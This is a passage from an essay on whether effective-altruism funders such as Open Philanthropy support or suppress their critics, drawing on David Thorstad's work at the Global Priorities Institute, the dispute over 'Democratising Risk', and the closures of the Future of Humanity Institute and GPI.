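A donor who spends a lot on existential risk has a selfish reason to want honest criticism. Haimes counted $136 million in AI safety spending by Open Philanthropy in 2024. Suppose an institute that costs $3 million has a 5 percent chance of showing that half of that spending is wasted. If the donor then moved the money to something useful, the expected saving would be $3.4 million in the first year alone, which is more than the institute costs.

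The timing of the awards fits this reading. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published Thorstad's paper on the time of perils in March 2022. Open Philanthropy then made three more awards, totaling $7.9 million, the last of them three months after his paper on mistakes in calculating the value of prevention. GPI also published his working paper on the power-seeking theorems in 2024, after he had left for Vanderbilt. The publication list GPI left when it closed includes that paper and four of his other critical papers.

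The awards supported an institute with about 15 full-time researchers, and whoever approved them may not have thought about Thorstad at all. So they show only that his criticism didn't make the funder stop funding the institute.

A small grant for Thorstad's blog, *Reflective Altruism*, is more direct evidence, because the donor knew he was funding a critic. While still at GPI, Thorstad asked for $1,000 on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support. He wanted to pay for web hosting, Twitter and text-to-speech, and warned that anyone who thought near-term existential risk was very high might consider him "among the worst people ever born". Within 12 hours, Austin Chen had offered $2,000. Chen had many disagreements with Thorstad but thought it good that someone was keeping longtermists honest. He later wondered whether he should have given only $1,000, since he had been comparing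 the request with much larger grants.

Effective altruists also gave Thorstad a prize and detailed replies. He might not have found more support elsewhere. Thorstad says that when leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism, the most common reason is that referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. One editor turned down his paper on the power-seeking theorems partly out of fear that a published critique would make its targets look more like scientists. If mainstream philosophers won't discuss these arguments, an institute funded by people who believe them may be one of the few places where someone can spend years criticising them.

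### A critic who makes the funder look open-minded

That editor's fear also supports a less flattering account of GPI, in which employing a critic gave effective altruism credibility. When a serious philosopher criticizes a view, outsiders infer that it is worth arguing about. A movement that employs a critic also looks open to correction, whether or not it corrects anything. When GPI closed, BarkBellowRoar wrote in *BarkBellowRoar's quick takes* that it had been important in establishing effective altruism as a legitimate field of academic research. Thorstad's papers in leading journals presumably helped with that, even though he argues in them against much of what the movement does.

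On this account, the funder influences what people study and who gets hired more than what any one person concludes. An update from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gives some evidence for this. GPI worried that its research might become too "ivory-tower", and planned closer contact with the people who set effective altruism's priorities so that they could help steer its research. People who find longtermism silly are also unlikely to come through the effective altruism movement, which GPI said played an important role in its hiring pipeline.

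The topics do lean towards the movement's concerns. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists 13 works under risks from AI. Two are Thorstad's critiques, and four, by Elliott Thornley and his co-authors, are about designing AI agents that let people shut them down. GPI's *Working Papers Series* took drafts from researchers at GPI and elsewhere, but only on topics central to its agenda. An institute can reasonably have an agenda, but even its critics then give their attention to the funder's question. A critic who spends three years on whether the far future should dominate our decisions can't spend that time on problems such as malaria, even if he concludes that it shouldn't.

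Thorstad sees something similar in AI research. On Haimes's podcast, he said that people had pushed to focus the term "AI safety", and the money for it, on existential risk. This makes it harder to get funding for work on other dangers, such as military uses of AI.

### Thorstad on donors and beliefs

Thorstad has also criticised the donors' influence. In *Billionaire philanthropy*, he points out that effective altruists are committed in theory to following the evidence, but that a few people control much of the money. He names Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency business collapsed in 2022, and now Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the foundation Good Ventures. (Good Ventures, in *Global Priorities Institute*, lists the $3,298,715 grant as one of its own.) He suggests that wealthy donors have conservative biases, which may be why effective altruists have reacted so little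 to critics who want to change institutions. He also thinks donors tend to favour the methods that made them rich, even in fields where those methods may not work.

Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad should argue that some other use of the money would be better before speculating about why people disagree with him. He added that anyone could speculate about Thorstad's motives in the same way, since Thorstad is a humanities professor whose colleagues might disapprove if he praised billionaires.

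This has some merit, though Thorstad's own example concerns referees. His draft on the mistakes in valuing prevention said that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be far from astronomical. A referee thought this claim too weak, so Thorstad changed it to say that short-term projects would often be better than long-term ones. Critics can evidently face pressure from academic philosophers to strengthen their conclusions, as well as any pressure from donors to soften them.

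Another forum user, Jason, preferred to talk about conflicts of interest, which can be raised without proving that anyone is biased. He thought a person's interests hardly matter in chess, where everyone can see the whole board, but matter a great deal when a politician votes on the basis of classified information. He put philosophy near chess and billionaire philanthropy somewhere in the middle.

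The comparison also works well for risk estimates. Anyone can check Thorstad's algebra about constant risk, so it doesn't matter who paid him. But Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics depends on judgement he hasn't published, and the private accounts of how a pandemic could end humanity depend on information kept secret. Readers have to trust the people behind these claims, so it is reasonable to ask where they work and what they have to lose.

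Donors don't always influence a movement in the way one would expect. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had funded efforts to reduce mass incarceration when the rest of the effective altruism movement showed little interest in it.

### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a much less pleasant experience with *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that an outlook they called the techno-utopian approach dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines longtermism with total utilitarianism and the hope that technology will transform humanity. They thought few people share this outlook and that a field which claims to protect everyone should make its decisions more democratically.

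Along with their paper, Cremer and Kemp published an account of writing it. They said many effective altruists who read drafts had disagreed politely and improved the arguments. Others accused them of lacking rigour, or replied that the movement was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the approach the paper described didn't exist or didn't dominate. By their account, some of these readers then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders, and senior scholars told the pair privately that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose access to its money. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

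Their account is one side of the dispute, and readers also advise against publishing papers they think are bad. The paper didn't end Kemp's work on extreme risks, since he led *Climate Endgame* from Cambridge the next year. But researchers who expect funders to punish criticism will keep quiet even if no funder would have done so, and the funders may never hear what they think.

Thorstad mostly disputes the movement's numbers, whereas Cremer and Kemp disputed its outlook and who gets to decide. Funded institutes may be comfortable with criticism of the numbers but much less comfortable with criticism of who produces them. Two cases can't establish that, especially since the papers also differ in style and method, but it is a better guess than that such institutes either welcome all criticism or suppress it.

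### Two closures

FHI and GPI have both closed since then, but there is little evidence that their critics won or that anyone punished the institutes for what they published.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* reports that Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, wrote that bureaucracy had suffocated the institute.

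Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in a magazine that itself takes money from Open Philanthropy, gives a longer account of the institute's closure. FHI wanted to hire quickly and work with industry, while the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals. The university found FHI difficult to deal with, and a former colleague said that FHI had suffered badly for being uncooperative. The university told Bostrom that it didn't have the capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the closure was related to his 1996 email about race, for which he had apologised, and the university said no.

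The freeze began in 2020, before *Democratising Risk* and two years before Thorstad's blog, so neither can have caused it. Open Philanthropy had enough money to shape the field's research, but it couldn't keep FHI, the field's best-known institute, open. Ough also reports that FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and that this was poorly received.

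GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing announcement, writing only that interested researchers would continue many threads of its work. Open Philanthropy lists no award to GPI after October 2023, but a missing grant could mean that the funder had lost interest, that GPI had stopped asking, or that the university had other plans. In the meantime, Greaves had given up the directorship, and a reader of *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* had applauded GPI's turn towards empirical economics. Nothing public connects the closure to Thorstad, who had left almost two years earlier.

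### Evidence that would settle more

One visible critic is roughly what we would expect both at an open institute and at one that keeps a critic for show. The two kinds of institute would treat critics differently over time.

Contract renewals are the simplest thing to compare. Suppose an open institute renews 80 percent of contracts, critics' included, while a biased one renews only 50 percent of critics' contracts. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that an institute is open should move to 62 percent after one critic's renewal and to 91 percent after five in a row. Thorstad left for an assistant professorship, so his career doesn't provide even one clear case. Researchers also can't use renewals to find people who never applied, or who dropped a paper after a friendly warning like the ones Cremer and Kemp describe. Finding them would take confidential interviews with former fellows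 and rejected applicants.

Grants to critics would help if funders also published the applications they turned down. Chen's $2,000 shows that one donor in the movement would knowingly pay for criticism, though he called the amount very small. It would be more impressive if a large funder paid a critic's salary for several years at a university that didn't depend on its money, especially if the critic rejected the movement's ethics as well as its risk estimates.

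The case for paying critics depends on whether criticism changes spending, which is the hardest thing to find evidence for. In the example above, the institute saves $3.4 million only if the donor moves the money when the critic turns out to be right. Thorstad recalls that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its better-known reports, and that it didn't always act on the unenthusiastic ones. Reviewers can be wrong, so that isn't damning. A change in spending after a critique wouldn't prove much either, since spending on AI safety also depends on how fast AI improves and how much money donors have.

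Before commissioning a review of an estimate like Ord's 1 in 30, a funder could commit in writing to cutting its biosecurity budget by a set amount if the reviewer convinced it that the risk was 1 in 3,000. This would make the test much clearer, because anyone could compare the promised cut with the next year's grants.
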